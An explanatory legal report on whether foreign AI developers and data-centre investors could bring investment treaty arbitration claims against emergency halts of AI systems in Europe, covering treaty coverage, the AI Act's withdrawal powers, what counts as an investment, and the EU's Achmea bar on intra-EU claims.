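# Investment treaty claims by foreign AI developers against emergency halts in Europe

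## How a foreign company can bring a state to arbitration over a halt

An investment treaty is an agreement in which states promise to protect the investments that each other's companies and citizens make on their territory. Most are between two states and are called bilateral investment treaties, or BITs. Unlike most international agreements, investment treaties give private companies a way to enforce them. A foreign investor who thinks a government has broken its promises can usually claim compensation from that government before a panel of arbitrators, without going through the government's own courts. This is called investor-state arbitration. The state where the investment is located is the host state, and the state of the investor's nationality is the home state.

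For decades, the typical claimant in an investment treaty case owned a mine, an oil concession or a power station. AI now depends on similar assets. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, cites a UN report that data centres made up more than 20% of the world's greenfield investment (investment in newly built facilities) in 2025. A government that fears what an AI system might do could order an emergency halt, which is an urgent order by a public authority to stop training, running or offering an AI system, or to shut a computing site. If a European authority gave such an order to a foreign company, the company could respond with a treaty claim. No tribunal is known to have issued an award (a binding decision) on such an order. The rules for treaty claims are settled law, but how they would apply to an AI halt must mostly be inferred from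 treaty texts and from cases in other industries.

### What the host state promises

Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a client alert from a law firm that could earn fees from investment treaty claims, lists the promises states usually make in these treaties. The state promises not to expropriate an investment without compensation, either by outright seizure or by indirect expropriation, where the owner keeps the title but loses most of the investment's value, use or control. It also promises fair and equitable treatment (FET), a standard against arbitrary, discriminatory or procedurally unfair conduct, which many tribunals also read as protecting expectations that the state itself created. Finally, it promises to protect the investment's security, treat the investor no worse than local companies or investors from third countries, and let money move in and out of the country.

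A foreign company challenging a halt would probably rely mainly on the treaty's rules on expropriation and fair and equitable treatment (FET). It could also claim a breach of equal treatment if the authority stopped its lab but let a comparable domestic one keep running.

None of these promises forbids a halt as such. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi stress in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2026) that states keep their power to regulate in the public interest. A measure that a state adopts in good faith, without discrimination and with due process can be lawful even if it hurts the investor, so a claimant has to show more than a loss.

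### From consent to a tribunal

A company can take a state to arbitration only if the state has agreed to it. In commercial arbitration, the two sides agree to it in a contract, but in an investment treaty the state offers in advance to arbitrate with any qualifying investor. The investor accepts by filing a claim. A US lab or a Gulf fund therefore needs no contract with the government that shut its site. Once the investor has accepted, the state cannot withdraw its consent.

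The offer applies only if a treaty is in force between the home state and the host state, and the claimant and its asset fall within that treaty's definitions. Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 investment treaties in force, but many pairs of countries have none. Many treaties also require the investor to give notice and then wait, often for six months, so that the two sides can try to settle. Some require the investor to try the local courts first, or to give up parallel court cases.

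A tribunal usually has three members, who serve for that case only. The investor names one arbitrator, the state names another, and the two sides try to agree on a president. If they can't agree, an outside authority appoints the president. Arbitrators are mostly lawyers, so in a dispute over an AI system's dangers they would rely on the parties' expert witnesses.

The tribunal applies the treaty and general international law to decide whether the state broke its promises. Domestic law still matters for some questions, such as what exactly the investor owned. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties explicitly bars a state from using its own law to justify breaching a treaty, so a halt order can be valid under national law and the state may still owe compensation. EU law is harder to classify, because it is part of the member states' domestic law and also rests on treaties between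 them. International law generally treats the acts of local authorities as acts of the state, so the state can also be liable for an order from a town hall or a regional regulator.

### Why the remedy is money

A tribunal that finds a breach normally orders the state to pay. It does not normally order the state to issue a permit or reverse a law, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. This is partly because the ICSID Convention, the treaty behind the World Bank's arbitration centre, obliges national courts to enforce only the part of an award that imposes payment. Foreign courts would not have to enforce an order to reopen a data centre. Some newer treaties state the limit explicitly. Under the EU-Canada trade agreement of 2016, for example, a tribunal may award only damages or the return of property, and the state may choose to pay instead.

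Tribunals can recommend or order interim measures while a case is running, but they are reluctant to do so when money could compensate for the loss, and appointing the arbitrators can take months. A treaty claim can later determine who bears the cost of a halt, but a developer who wants to restart a training run next week would have to ask a national or EU court to suspend the order, or persuade the government to lift it.

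The choice of forum affects how easily the investor can collect, and the difference is large for claims against EU states. ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, had registered 1,118 cases by 30 June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026), and 62% of the past year's new cases relied on BITs. Courts in ICSID member states must treat the payment part of an ICSID award like a final judgment of their own, and they may not re-examine the tribunal's jurisdiction or reasoning. A losing state can only ask another ICSID panel to annul the award on narrow grounds. Other treaty cases run under the rules of the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) or of bodies such as the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce. Courts in the country where such an arbitration has its legal seat can set the award aside. To enforce it in other countries, the investor relies on the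 New York Convention, which has more than 170 parties and lets courts refuse enforcement on a short list of grounds, including public policy.

Most states pay the damages awarded against them. Quinn Emanuel cites an ICSID study of its own awards up to the end of 2021, which found voluntary payment or settlement in about 90% of the damages awards whose outcome was known. Spain is the conspicuous European exception, with many unpaid energy awards.

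### Four kinds of halt

A halt can hit an AI business at several points, and the investor loses something different each time.

- **Withdrawal of a model from the market.** The developer keeps the model and can go on selling it elsewhere, but loses its customers in the territory.
- **A stop to training.** The product does not exist yet, so the loss consists of idle hardware, delay and whatever the finished model would have earned.
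- **Closure of a data centre.** Land, buildings and grid connections stay where they are and earn nothing. The landlord, the tenant and the lenders can all lose money on one order.
- **Seizure of control.** The site or company keeps running, with the state deciding how. The Dutch government's emergency order over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia belongs roughly here.

Eftekhar, who advises at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal and also practises in investment arbitration, expects states to use several of these. The article's likely measures include blocking AI platforms, revoking licences and closing data centres on environmental grounds. Governments have already restricted construction. Ireland's energy regulator stopped new data-centre grid connections around Dublin in 2021, and the moratorium effectively ended only in December 2025, with demanding conditions attached. Unlike a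 freeze on new connections, which mostly affects people who have yet to build, an emergency halt stops something that is already running, after the investor has spent the money.

### What the European Commission can order

At EU level, the main power over the largest models is Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with certain duties under the Act. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union, it can ask for measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw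 it or recall it.

The evaluation comes under a separate power. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, only the request to reduce risk depends on such an evaluation. A withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, but it does not have to. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

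A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act as adopted in 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change Article 93. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks every passage that the package changed, and nothing in Article 93 is marked.

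The article does not mention stopping a training run or closing a site. An authority that wanted to do either would probably have to use other law, most likely national rules on public safety, energy, planning or security. A member state that closes a campus under its own law is the obvious respondent to a claim, but if the Commission asks for a withdrawal, it is much less clear whom the developer could sue, because the EU is not a party to its members' BITs.

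### A short halt: the US order of June 2026

The clearest recent example of a halt comes from the United States. On 9 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from both models, citing national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

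The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and trained a new filter against the technique. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the Commerce Department imposed the block and that the block has ended, and adds that Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations that the government had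 approved.

The halt lasted 19 days, from the order to restored access. Anthropic could not have brought a treaty claim over it, since a US company is not a foreign investor in the United States. Its complaint still resembled much of what an investor argues in a fair and equitable treatment (FET) claim. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

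If a European government had done the same to a foreign developer, the halt would have ended well before a six-month waiting period did. The developer could still have claimed for its losses, but expropriation would have been hard to prove. Lightfoot and colleagues doubt that even a week-long block on several social media sites in Sri Lanka would meet the threshold, and a 19-day halt is not much longer.

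### Many predictions, few cases

Several writers in 2026 expect AI disputes to reach treaty tribunals. Eftekhar considers such disputes very likely, if they do not exist already. Lightfoot and colleagues predict that technology claims will rise, and say that swift, narrowly targeted rules for AI companies could easily lead to them. Quinn Emanuel urges investors in data centres to arrange their treaty protection before any dispute is foreseeable. Most of these writers have something to gain. The law firm Cooley, which employs two of the Lightfoot study's three authors, published the study jointly with the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, and Quinn Emanuel was writing for clients.

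The Lightfoot study lists only 14 technology disputes since 2003, none of them about a halt of AI. Nine were still pending. Of the other five, one ended in a decision for the state, one was discontinued and two settled. The only reported payment was US$3.5 million from Ecuador to IBM. The fifth never became a case. Uber gave notice of a dispute in 2019 after Colombia ordered it to stop its ride-hailing service, and a few months later a Colombian court revoked the order. The list was compiled by hand and uses a narrow definition of technology, so it probably misses some disputes. Even so, UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) counts 1,463 known treaty cases by the end of 2025, which puts technology at around one in a hundred.

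The same UN figures show no general surge. Investors filed at least 56 known cases in 2025, and yearly filings since 2022 have stayed below the levels of 2015 to 2021. AI claims could still go against that trend, because the sums at stake are new. But the forecast is based on the growth of investment and regulation, and hardly at all on filed claims.

### A hypothetical campus

There is no real case to study, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Suppose a fund from the United Arab Emirates owns a €4 billion training campus in an EU member state. A US lab rents the campus through an Irish subsidiary and trains its models there. The member state's government, citing an emergency, orders the campus to stop operating for 90 days. It renews the order twice and then makes it permanent.

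The temporary orders add up to 270 days. If the fund gave notice on the first day under a treaty with a six-month waiting period, it could file at about the time the second renewal began, while the government was still calling the stop temporary. By then the lab could move its work to another site, if it found one with enough chips and power, but the fund would be left with a campus that cannot move and a tenant with little reason to keep paying. Three companies from three countries would have lost money on the same order, and each would need its own treaty to claim it back.

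## Which AI companies and assets a treaty protects

Whether a foreign company can bring a treaty claim over a halt depends first on its nationality. Most of the largest AI developers are American, and the United States has no investment treaty with the EU as a whole, or with Germany, France, Ireland, the Netherlands or the UK. China has investment treaties with almost every EU member. A Chinese company would therefore often be better placed than an American one to challenge a European halt.

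Protection also depends on the kind of asset. The owner of a data centre can easily show that it has an investment in the host state, but a developer that only sells access to a model over the internet might not be able to.

### Treaties by home state

UNCTAD, the UN trade body, lists US investment treaties in force with nine EU members on the *United States of America* page of its public treaty database: Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. All date from the 1990s. None covers Dublin, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris or London, the traditional centres of Europe's data-centre industry.

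For Chinese investors, Schreuer (2026), in *European Legislation and Obligations under Public International Law*, lists treaties in force with every EU member except Ireland. Schreuer, a leading authority on the ICSID Convention, wrote this opinion at the request of a disputes law firm, but the list itself is easy to check. What a Chinese company could do with these treaties depends on the arbitration clause:

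- **Broad clauses.** Fourteen members, including Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, agreed to arbitrate investment disputes in general.
- **Narrow clauses.** Twelve members, including Italy, Poland, Austria, Denmark and Hungary, agreed to arbitrate only disputes about expropriation, or only about how much compensation is due for one.

Under a narrow clause, a Chinese company could not directly bring a claim for unfair treatment, and it might not be able to ask the tribunal whether an expropriation took place. Schreuer cites two tribunals, in cases against Peru and Yemen, that read such clauses as covering that question, but a tribunal in a 2017 case against Mongolia rejected that reading. The stricter reading would leave little for a tribunal to decide after an AI halt, because a government is unlikely to call its own safety order an expropriation. Investors sometimes try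 to use a broader clause from another of the host state's treaties, relying on the state's promise to treat them as well as investors from third countries. Tribunals have disagreed on whether they can.

Investment treaties protect Gulf investors in many EU countries, but not all. According to UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates* page, the UAE has treaties in force with 16 EU members, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland. It signed one with the Netherlands in 2013 that never entered into force, and the page lists none with Ireland, Spain or Denmark. Belgium and Luxembourg have also signed treaties with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Wykaz dwustronnych umów inwestycyjnych* (2026), the Polish edition of the EU's official list of its members' investment treaties with non-EU countries.

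Older treaties protect Canadian investors in seven central and eastern European EU members. The EU-Canada trade agreement (CETA) would replace these treaties and let Canadian investors bring claims against any EU member before a standing tribunal. Most of CETA has applied provisionally since 2017, but its system for investor claims cannot start until every member state has ratified it. At the end of 2025, several had not, including France and Italy.

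Japan has no BITs with EU members, and the 2019 EU-Japan trade agreement opens markets to investors but does not let them bring claims against states. Japanese companies can bring claims against the UK under the Pacific trade agreement CPTPP, which the UK joined in December 2024.

British investors are losing treaty protection in parts of the EU. *Annex 1* (2016), a list by the law firm Crowell & Moring, names 12 EU members that had investment treaties with the UK. UNCTAD's *United Kingdom* page now lists the treaty with Poland as terminated, and in *UK/Poland* (2025), an exchange of diplomatic notes, the two governments agreed to end its remaining legal effects. Britain signed a similar agreement with Czechia in 2024. The EU-UK trade agreement that followed Brexit does not let investors sue.

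| Investor's home state | Investor arbitration against EU members |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Nine members, all in central and eastern Europe |
| China | Every member except Ireland, but 12 treaties have narrow clauses |
| United Arab Emirates | 16 members, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland |
| Canada | Seven members under older treaties; CETA's system not yet in force at the end of 2025 |
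| Japan | No bilateral treaties |
| United Kingdom | A shrinking number of treaties, 12 in 2016 |

If the UK ordered the halt, a US developer would have no investment treaty to rely on. An Emirati investor could use the *Agreement between the UK and United Arab Emirates* (1994), in force since December 1993. A Chinese investor could use a treaty that Crowell & Moring's *Annex 2* (2016) dates to 1986, but the treaty's arbitration clause covers only the amount of compensation for an expropriation. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments, may add some protection for companies that own power plants.

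### What US companies have in western Europe

American companies in western Europe have some protection under older agreements. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the United States concluded treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation, or close equivalents, with countries including Italy, Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each treaty protects the property of one country's companies in the other, but only a company's government can bring a claim under it, usually before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states.

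The leading case, *Elettronica Sicula* (ELSI), also concerns an emergency order over an electronics plant. The US company Raytheon owned ELSI, which made microwave tubes, cathode-ray tubes and semiconductor devices in Palermo. The plant had never made enough money to support itself, and in March 1968 Raytheon decided to close it and sell its assets in an orderly way. On 1 April, with close to 900 jobs at stake, the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the plant for six months. ELSI filed for bankruptcy within weeks. A higher Italian official annulled the requisition in August 1969, 16 months after it began.

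The United States brought the case in 1987, claiming about $12.7 million plus interest because, it argued, the requisition had prevented the orderly sale. In 1989 a chamber of the ICJ ruled for Italy by four votes to one. Given ELSI's finances, the chamber was not convinced that the company could still have carried out an orderly sale when the mayor acted, so the United States had not shown that the requisition caused the loss. The chamber also found that the requisition was not arbitrary in the sense of the treaty, even though the Italian authorities had annulled it, because an act can be unlawful under local law without being arbitrary under international law.

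The judgment came 21 years after the requisition. Throughout, Raytheon also depended on its government's willingness to pursue the case. A US lab halted by a western European government would be in the same position, and the US government might prefer to negotiate or use trade measures. If the lab had been rapidly using up its cash before the halt, it would also have to show that the halt, rather than its finances, caused the loss.

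### Gaining a treaty through a holding company

A company without a useful treaty can sometimes gain the protection of one by owning its investment through a holding company in another country, because many treaties define a company's nationality by where it is incorporated. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), a majority of the tribunal let a Lithuanian company claim against Ukraine although Ukrainians owned 99% of it. Under other treaties, nationality also depends on where a company has its headquarters or who controls it.

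US technology companies often run their European business through Ireland, but an Irish holding company would be a poor choice for a claim against another EU member, because EU law bars investors from one member state from bringing treaty claims against another. The holding company would have to be outside the EU. The Official Journal of the European Union lists treaties that Belgium and Luxembourg have with, among others, Singapore, Hong Kong and the UAE, which are all common places to set up holding companies.

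Tribunals generally accept corporate restructuring to gain treaty protection if it happens early enough. In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), the tribunal accepted that an oil company could add a Dutch holding company to its corporate structure to protect itself against future disputes, but not to bring claims over existing ones. Quinn Emanuel advises data-centre investors to plan early for the same reason, and adds that a genuine structure can qualify even if the treaty influenced the choice of country.

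In *Philip Morris v. Australia*, the tobacco group restructured too late to gain treaty protection. The Australian government announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 a Hong Kong company in the Philip Morris group acquired the group's Australian business, and later that year it filed a claim under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case because bringing the claim was an abuse of rights. It found that the dispute had been foreseeable when the group restructured, and that the main, if not the only, purpose of restructuring was to gain treaty protection.

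Applying this test to an AI halt requires inference. The EU's general power to have a model withdrawn probably does not make a dispute with every developer foreseeable, since the Philip Morris tribunal relied on a specific policy the government had already announced. A US lab that moved its European assets under a Singaporean company today would probably be in time, but one that did so after a minister had said the government was considering closing its campus would probably be too late. Cases in between are harder to predict, such as a move made after a serious incident or after the European Commission has opened an evaluation of the lab's model.

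Some treaties also contain a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets the host state refuse protection to a company that is owned or controlled by investors from a third country and has no substantial business in its supposed home state. An empty holding company would be vulnerable, but having staff, offices and real decisions to make there would make it safer. Tribunals disagree on whether a state must invoke the clause before the investor files its claim. Many older European treaties have no such clause.

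### What counts as an investment

Most treaties define an investment as every kind of asset and then give examples, such as land, shares, loans, contracts, licences and intellectual property. If the case goes to ICSID, the asset must also count as an investment under Article 25 of the ICSID Convention, which does not define the word. Many tribunals use criteria named after *Salini v. Morocco* (2001), a case about two Italian companies that built a stretch of motorway:

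1. The investor contributed money or other assets.
2. The project lasted for some time.
3. The investor took a risk.
4. The project contributed to the host state's economic development.

Tribunals disagree on how strict these criteria are. The fourth is the most controversial, and Lightfoot and colleagues note that tribunals outside ICSID tend to use only the first three. This matters for claims against Poland, the only EU member outside the ICSID Convention. Tribunals also tend to assess a project as a whole, so a part that would not qualify alone can still be protected.

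**Data centres and shares.** A data centre easily meets all four criteria. The owner has spent large sums on a building that stays in place for decades, and the owner's return depends on demand for computing. Permits, leases and grid-connection rights may also qualify, which helps a tenant that owns no buildings. Treaties typically list shares as an example of an investment, which matters because a foreign investor usually owns a data centre through a local company. That company normally has the nationality of the host state and often cannot sue under the treaty, but the foreign shareholder can claim for damage to its shares.

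Many treaties cover loans and bonds, so a foreign bank or fund that financed the campus could have its own claim. Some treaties exclude short-term commercial debt or require a link to a business in the host state. Quinn Emanuel warns that a lender does not have a protected investment just because the borrower has one.

A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it responds, could qualify as intellectual property. McLaughlin (2023) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* that AI systems can qualify through copyright, patents or trade secrets, depending on domestic law. EU copyright law protects computer programs that are their author's own intellectual creation, and the European Patent Office grants patents on algorithms only if the invention has a technical character.

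Neither route fits weights very well, since a training process produces them automatically. Trade secrecy looks more promising. It covers information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab that guards its weights closely could meet these conditions, but not once it has published them, as DeepSeek and many others have.

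In *Bridgestone v. Panama* (2017), a dispute over tyre trademarks, the tribunal held that registering a trademark in a country is not enough to make it an investment there. The owner must also exploit it, for instance by making and promoting products under the mark or by licensing it to others. Lentner (2025), in *Generative AI and Copyright in the EU and the US*, expects tribunals to treat copyright the same way. If they applied this reasoning to model weights, a model that a lab licenses to local companies would be much more likely to qualify as an investment than a copy that is only stored on a local server.

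A lab has not yet sold or licensed anything from an unfinished model. It would have a stronger claim if it relied on the lease, the chips and the money it spent on the training run, and presented the half-trained model as part of that project.

**Training data** is the most doubtful asset. No published award decides whether data is an investment. EU law gives people rights over their personal data and does not make a company its owner, but a company can have rights in a database it compiled. Of the scholars McLaughlin discusses, Horváth and Klinkmüller argue that data involves no risk and that raw data adds nothing to a country's development. Mitchell and Hepburn doubt that data itself qualifies, but think a business built on moving data across borders could. McLaughlin thinks data is more likely to qualify, because the definition "every kind of asset" is easy to meet.

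A case over seismic data suggests how a claimant can avoid the problem. Three members of the Einarsson family are claiming US$534.4 million from Canada under the former North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Their company surveyed the seabed and licensed the results to oil and gas companies, and they argue that Canadian court decisions and disclosure rules expropriated the investment. The Government of Canada's *Theodore David Einarsson, Harold Paul Einarsson and Russell John Einarsson* page lists the case as active, with a hearing held in March 2025. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Einarsson v. Canada and Data as Asset in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (2023), the family does not explicitly argue that the data was itself a protected investment. The family relies on the company, its shares and the loans made to it, and uses the data to explain why these investments lost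 value.

If an AI lab owned a local business that lost its value when it could no longer use the lab's weights or training data, the lab could base its treaty claim on that business. It would not need to prove that the weights or data are themselves investments.

### Investments in the host state's territory

Treaties usually protect only investments in the territory of the host state. A data centre there clearly meets this requirement, but the outcome of a case could depend on whether a model that runs on servers abroad and reaches local users over the internet also meets it.

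In *Apotex v. United States* (2013), a Canadian drug company brought a NAFTA claim over its attempts to sell generic medicines in the United States. It had spent heavily to meet US regulatory requirements, but it developed and made the medicines in Canada. The tribunal held that Apotex was an exporter with no investment in the United States, and that the money it spent preparing to sell there did not count as one.

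In *SGS v. Philippines* (2004), a Swiss company had a contract with the Philippine government to inspect goods before they were shipped to the country. Most of the inspections took place abroad, but the company had a liaison office in Manila that employed several people and coordinated much of the work. The tribunal treated the service as a single whole and found a sufficient link to the Philippines.

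A developer that sells subscriptions to European users from servers in the United States looks more like Apotex. It has neither the local office nor the contract with the host government that SGS had. Lightfoot and colleagues are more generous and think any substantial business operations or economic impact in the host state would probably suffice. They list local customers and revenue among the possible links, but nearly every large exporter has those, and *Apotex* suggests that selling into a market is not enough. Lightfoot and colleagues also accept that a company without any physical presence risks being treated as a trader. A local subsidiary with staff, long-term contracts with local customers or rented local servers would each help the developer.

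Italy's data protection authority has twice imposed something close to an emergency halt on a foreign chatbot. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after making changes that the authority accepted. On 30 January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot. No treaty claim is known to have resulted from either order, and none of the companies would have had a good one.

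A treaty claim by OpenAI over Italy's 2023 halt of ChatGPT would have failed because OpenAI is a US company. The United States and Italy have only the 1948 friendship treaty at issue in the ELSI case. That treaty doesn't let investors bring claims themselves, so OpenAI would have had to ask the US government to bring a case. OpenAI also had no office in Italy, and ChatGPT was available there again within a month.

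DeepSeek's companies could invoke Italy's investment treaty with China, which has been in force since 1987, but its arbitration clause is narrow. The companies had also told the Italian authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, so it would be hard for them to argue before a tribunal that they had an investment there.

### Who has a treaty in the campus case

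In the hypothetical case, the Emirati fund's campus clearly qualifies as an investment. The US lab has a good case too, because it has a lease through its Irish subsidiary and presumably its own equipment on the site, and the US treaties also cover investments that a US company owns indirectly. The Irish subsidiary would face the bar on claims between EU members. So the outcome depends mainly on which member state ordered the halt:

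- **Both the fund and the lab have a treaty** in Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Romania and Slovakia.
- **Only the fund has one** in Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden.
- **Only the lab has one** in Bulgaria, Croatia, Latvia and Lithuania.
- **Neither has one** in Cyprus, Denmark, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain.

If the fund belongs to the Emirati state, the host government might object that the ICSID Convention does not cover disputes between states. McLaughlin notes that ICSID tribunals have been permissive towards state-owned companies, so this objection would probably fail if the fund invests commercially.

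In France or Germany, the fund could therefore bring a treaty claim over the campus, but the lab that trained the model would have to rely on the courts or the US government. In Ireland, neither could bring a treaty claim unless it had already placed its investment under a holding company in a country that has a treaty with Ireland.

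## What EU law does to investment claims: the Achmea judgment and its reach

EU law bars treaty claims by an investor from one member state against another member state, known as intra-EU claims. This would block a claim by the US lab's Irish subsidiary over a halt in France or Poland, but not one by the Emirati fund or a Chinese developer.

EU courts strictly apply the Achmea bar on intra-EU investment arbitration, but most arbitral tribunals have not accepted it. Courts in the United States, Britain and Australia have ruled for investors holding awards that EU courts would refuse to enforce. Even after winning, these investors can wait years to be paid.

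### The reasoning in *Achmea*

The bar originated in a case about health insurance. Slovakia opened its market to private insurers in 2004, and the Dutch group Achmea set up a subsidiary there. In 2007 Slovakia banned insurers from distributing profits from this business. Achmea brought a claim under a 1991 treaty between the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia, and in December 2012 a tribunal sitting in Frankfurt ordered Slovakia to pay €22.1 million.

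Slovakia asked the German courts to set the award aside, arguing that the treaty's arbitration clause had been incompatible with EU law since Slovakia joined the EU. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not share these doubts, but it referred the question to the EU's highest court. In *Slowakische Republik v Achmea BV* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with Slovakia. Its reasoning has three steps:

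1. **The tribunal might have to interpret EU law.** The treaty required tribunals to take account of the host state's law and of other agreements between the two states. EU law counts as both.
2. **The tribunal could not refer questions to the Court.** Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets national courts ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law, which keeps the interpretation uniform. Only a court or tribunal of a member state can do so, and an investment tribunal stands outside the judicial system of both states.
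3. **National courts could not fully correct the tribunal.** The award was final, and German law let a court review it only on limited grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a conflict with public policy.

The Court accepts limited judicial review of awards in commercial arbitration, where the parties freely choose to arbitrate. In *Achmea*, by contrast, two member states had agreed by treaty to remove disputes that might involve EU law from their own courts. Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids member states to settle disputes about the EU treaties by any method those treaties don't provide for. The Court concluded that Articles 267 and 344 rule out arbitration clauses like the one in the two states' treaty.

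The outcome was not obvious beforehand. Advocate General Melchior Wathelet had recommended upholding the clause in his independent opinion to the Court.

It was enough for the Court that a tribunal might have to interpret EU law. The Court did not consider whether the Frankfurt tribunal had done so or had made a mistake. A tribunal reviewing a halt under the EU's AI Act could hardly avoid interpreting the Act, so an intra-EU claim over such a halt would be a clear case of what the Court wanted to prevent.

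### From one clause to all intra-EU claims

In September 2021 the Court extended the rule to the Energy Charter Treaty, an investment treaty among dozens of countries. The EU was a party then but has since left. The case, *Republic of Moldova v Komstroy*, was about a Ukrainian electricity trader's claim against Moldova, so neither side came from the EU. But the tribunal had sat in Paris, and a French court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the treaty. The Court held that the treaty was part of EU law because the EU had concluded it. A tribunal applying the treaty would therefore be interpreting EU law, so an investor from one member state could not use the treaty's arbitration clause against another member state.

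A month later, the Court ruled out a possible way around the rule in *Poland v PL Holdings*. Poland's financial regulator had stripped a Luxembourg company of its voting rights in a Polish bank and forced it to sell its shares. The company won an arbitration award in Stockholm and argued that, even if the treaty clause was invalid, Poland had accepted arbitration by taking part without objecting in time. The Court held that a member state may not make a separate agreement with an investor that has the same content as an invalid treaty clause, and must challenge the arbitration instead. Sweden's Supreme Court set the award aside in December 2022. A member state that closed an Irish company's data centre therefore could not agree to arbitrate the dispute on the terms of an old investment treaty.

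Member states have also ended most of the BITs between them. In May 2020, 23 states signed an agreement that terminates these treaties and cancels their sunset clauses, which would otherwise have protected existing investments for another 10 to 20 years. Austria, Finland and Sweden did not sign, and neither did Ireland, which had no such treaties left. An intra-EU claim over an AI halt would therefore usually fail even without *Achmea*, because there would be no treaty to invoke.

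### Why tribunals still accept intra-EU claims

*Achmea* has had much less effect on arbitrators. Tribunals that accept intra-EU claims usually reason that their authority comes from the investment treaty, and that the EU treaties are a separate body of law. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, offers arbitration to investors from its other member countries and makes no explicit exception for claims within the EU. These tribunals doubt that a later judgment by the EU's court can withdraw an offer that a state made to a wider group of countries, especially once an investor has accepted it. ICSID tribunals add that they have no legal seat in any country, so neither national law nor the EU law that applies through it governs the arbitration.

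Tribunals were still hearing such claims in 2026. In January an ICSID tribunal decided the Czech utility ČEZ's €967 million claim against Bulgaria under the Energy Charter Treaty. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), which defended Bulgaria, reports that the tribunal dismissed every claim on the merits. Because it reached the merits, the tribunal presumably did not accept that EU law had removed its jurisdiction.

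*Green Power v. Spain* (2022) is the best-known exception. Two Danish solar investors brought a claim against Spain under the Energy Charter Treaty, and the tribunal unanimously declined jurisdiction. The arbitration had its legal seat in Stockholm, so the tribunal considered Swedish law, which includes EU law, in deciding whether there was a valid agreement to arbitrate. It held that EU law takes priority in relations between Denmark and Spain, and that Spain had therefore made no valid offer to arbitrate with Danish investors. The tribunal distinguished itself from ICSID tribunals, which have no legal seat, and this difference helps explain why most ICSID tribunals have not followed the decision.

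### Collecting an award inside the EU

Courts in the EU follow the Court of Justice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set the *Achmea* award aside in October 2018, and in July 2023 it held that German courts can declare an intra-EU ICSID claim inadmissible while the arbitration is still running.

The European Commission also uses state aid rules, which limit how member states may subsidise companies, to block payment of awards. Most of Spain's unpaid awards concern its cuts to renewable energy subsidies. In March 2025 the Commission barred Spain from paying one of them, worth €101 million, because it found that payment would be unlawful state aid. This objection would probably be weaker against an award for an AI halt, because the Spanish awards partly replace withdrawn subsidies, while an award for a closed campus would compensate the owner for damage.

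Seizing a state's assets inside the EU is difficult too. In October 2026 a Belgian court ruled for Spain against Blasket, a US company that buys and tries to collect unpaid awards, and Spain recovered €75.7 million, according to Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026).

### Collecting an award outside the EU

**United States.** Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in US courts, but an exception allows suits to confirm arbitral awards. Spain argued that the exception did not apply because EU law had prevented it from ever agreeing to arbitrate with EU investors. In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected this argument. It found that the Energy Charter Treaty contains an agreement to arbitrate, and that whether the agreement covers EU investors does not affect immunity.

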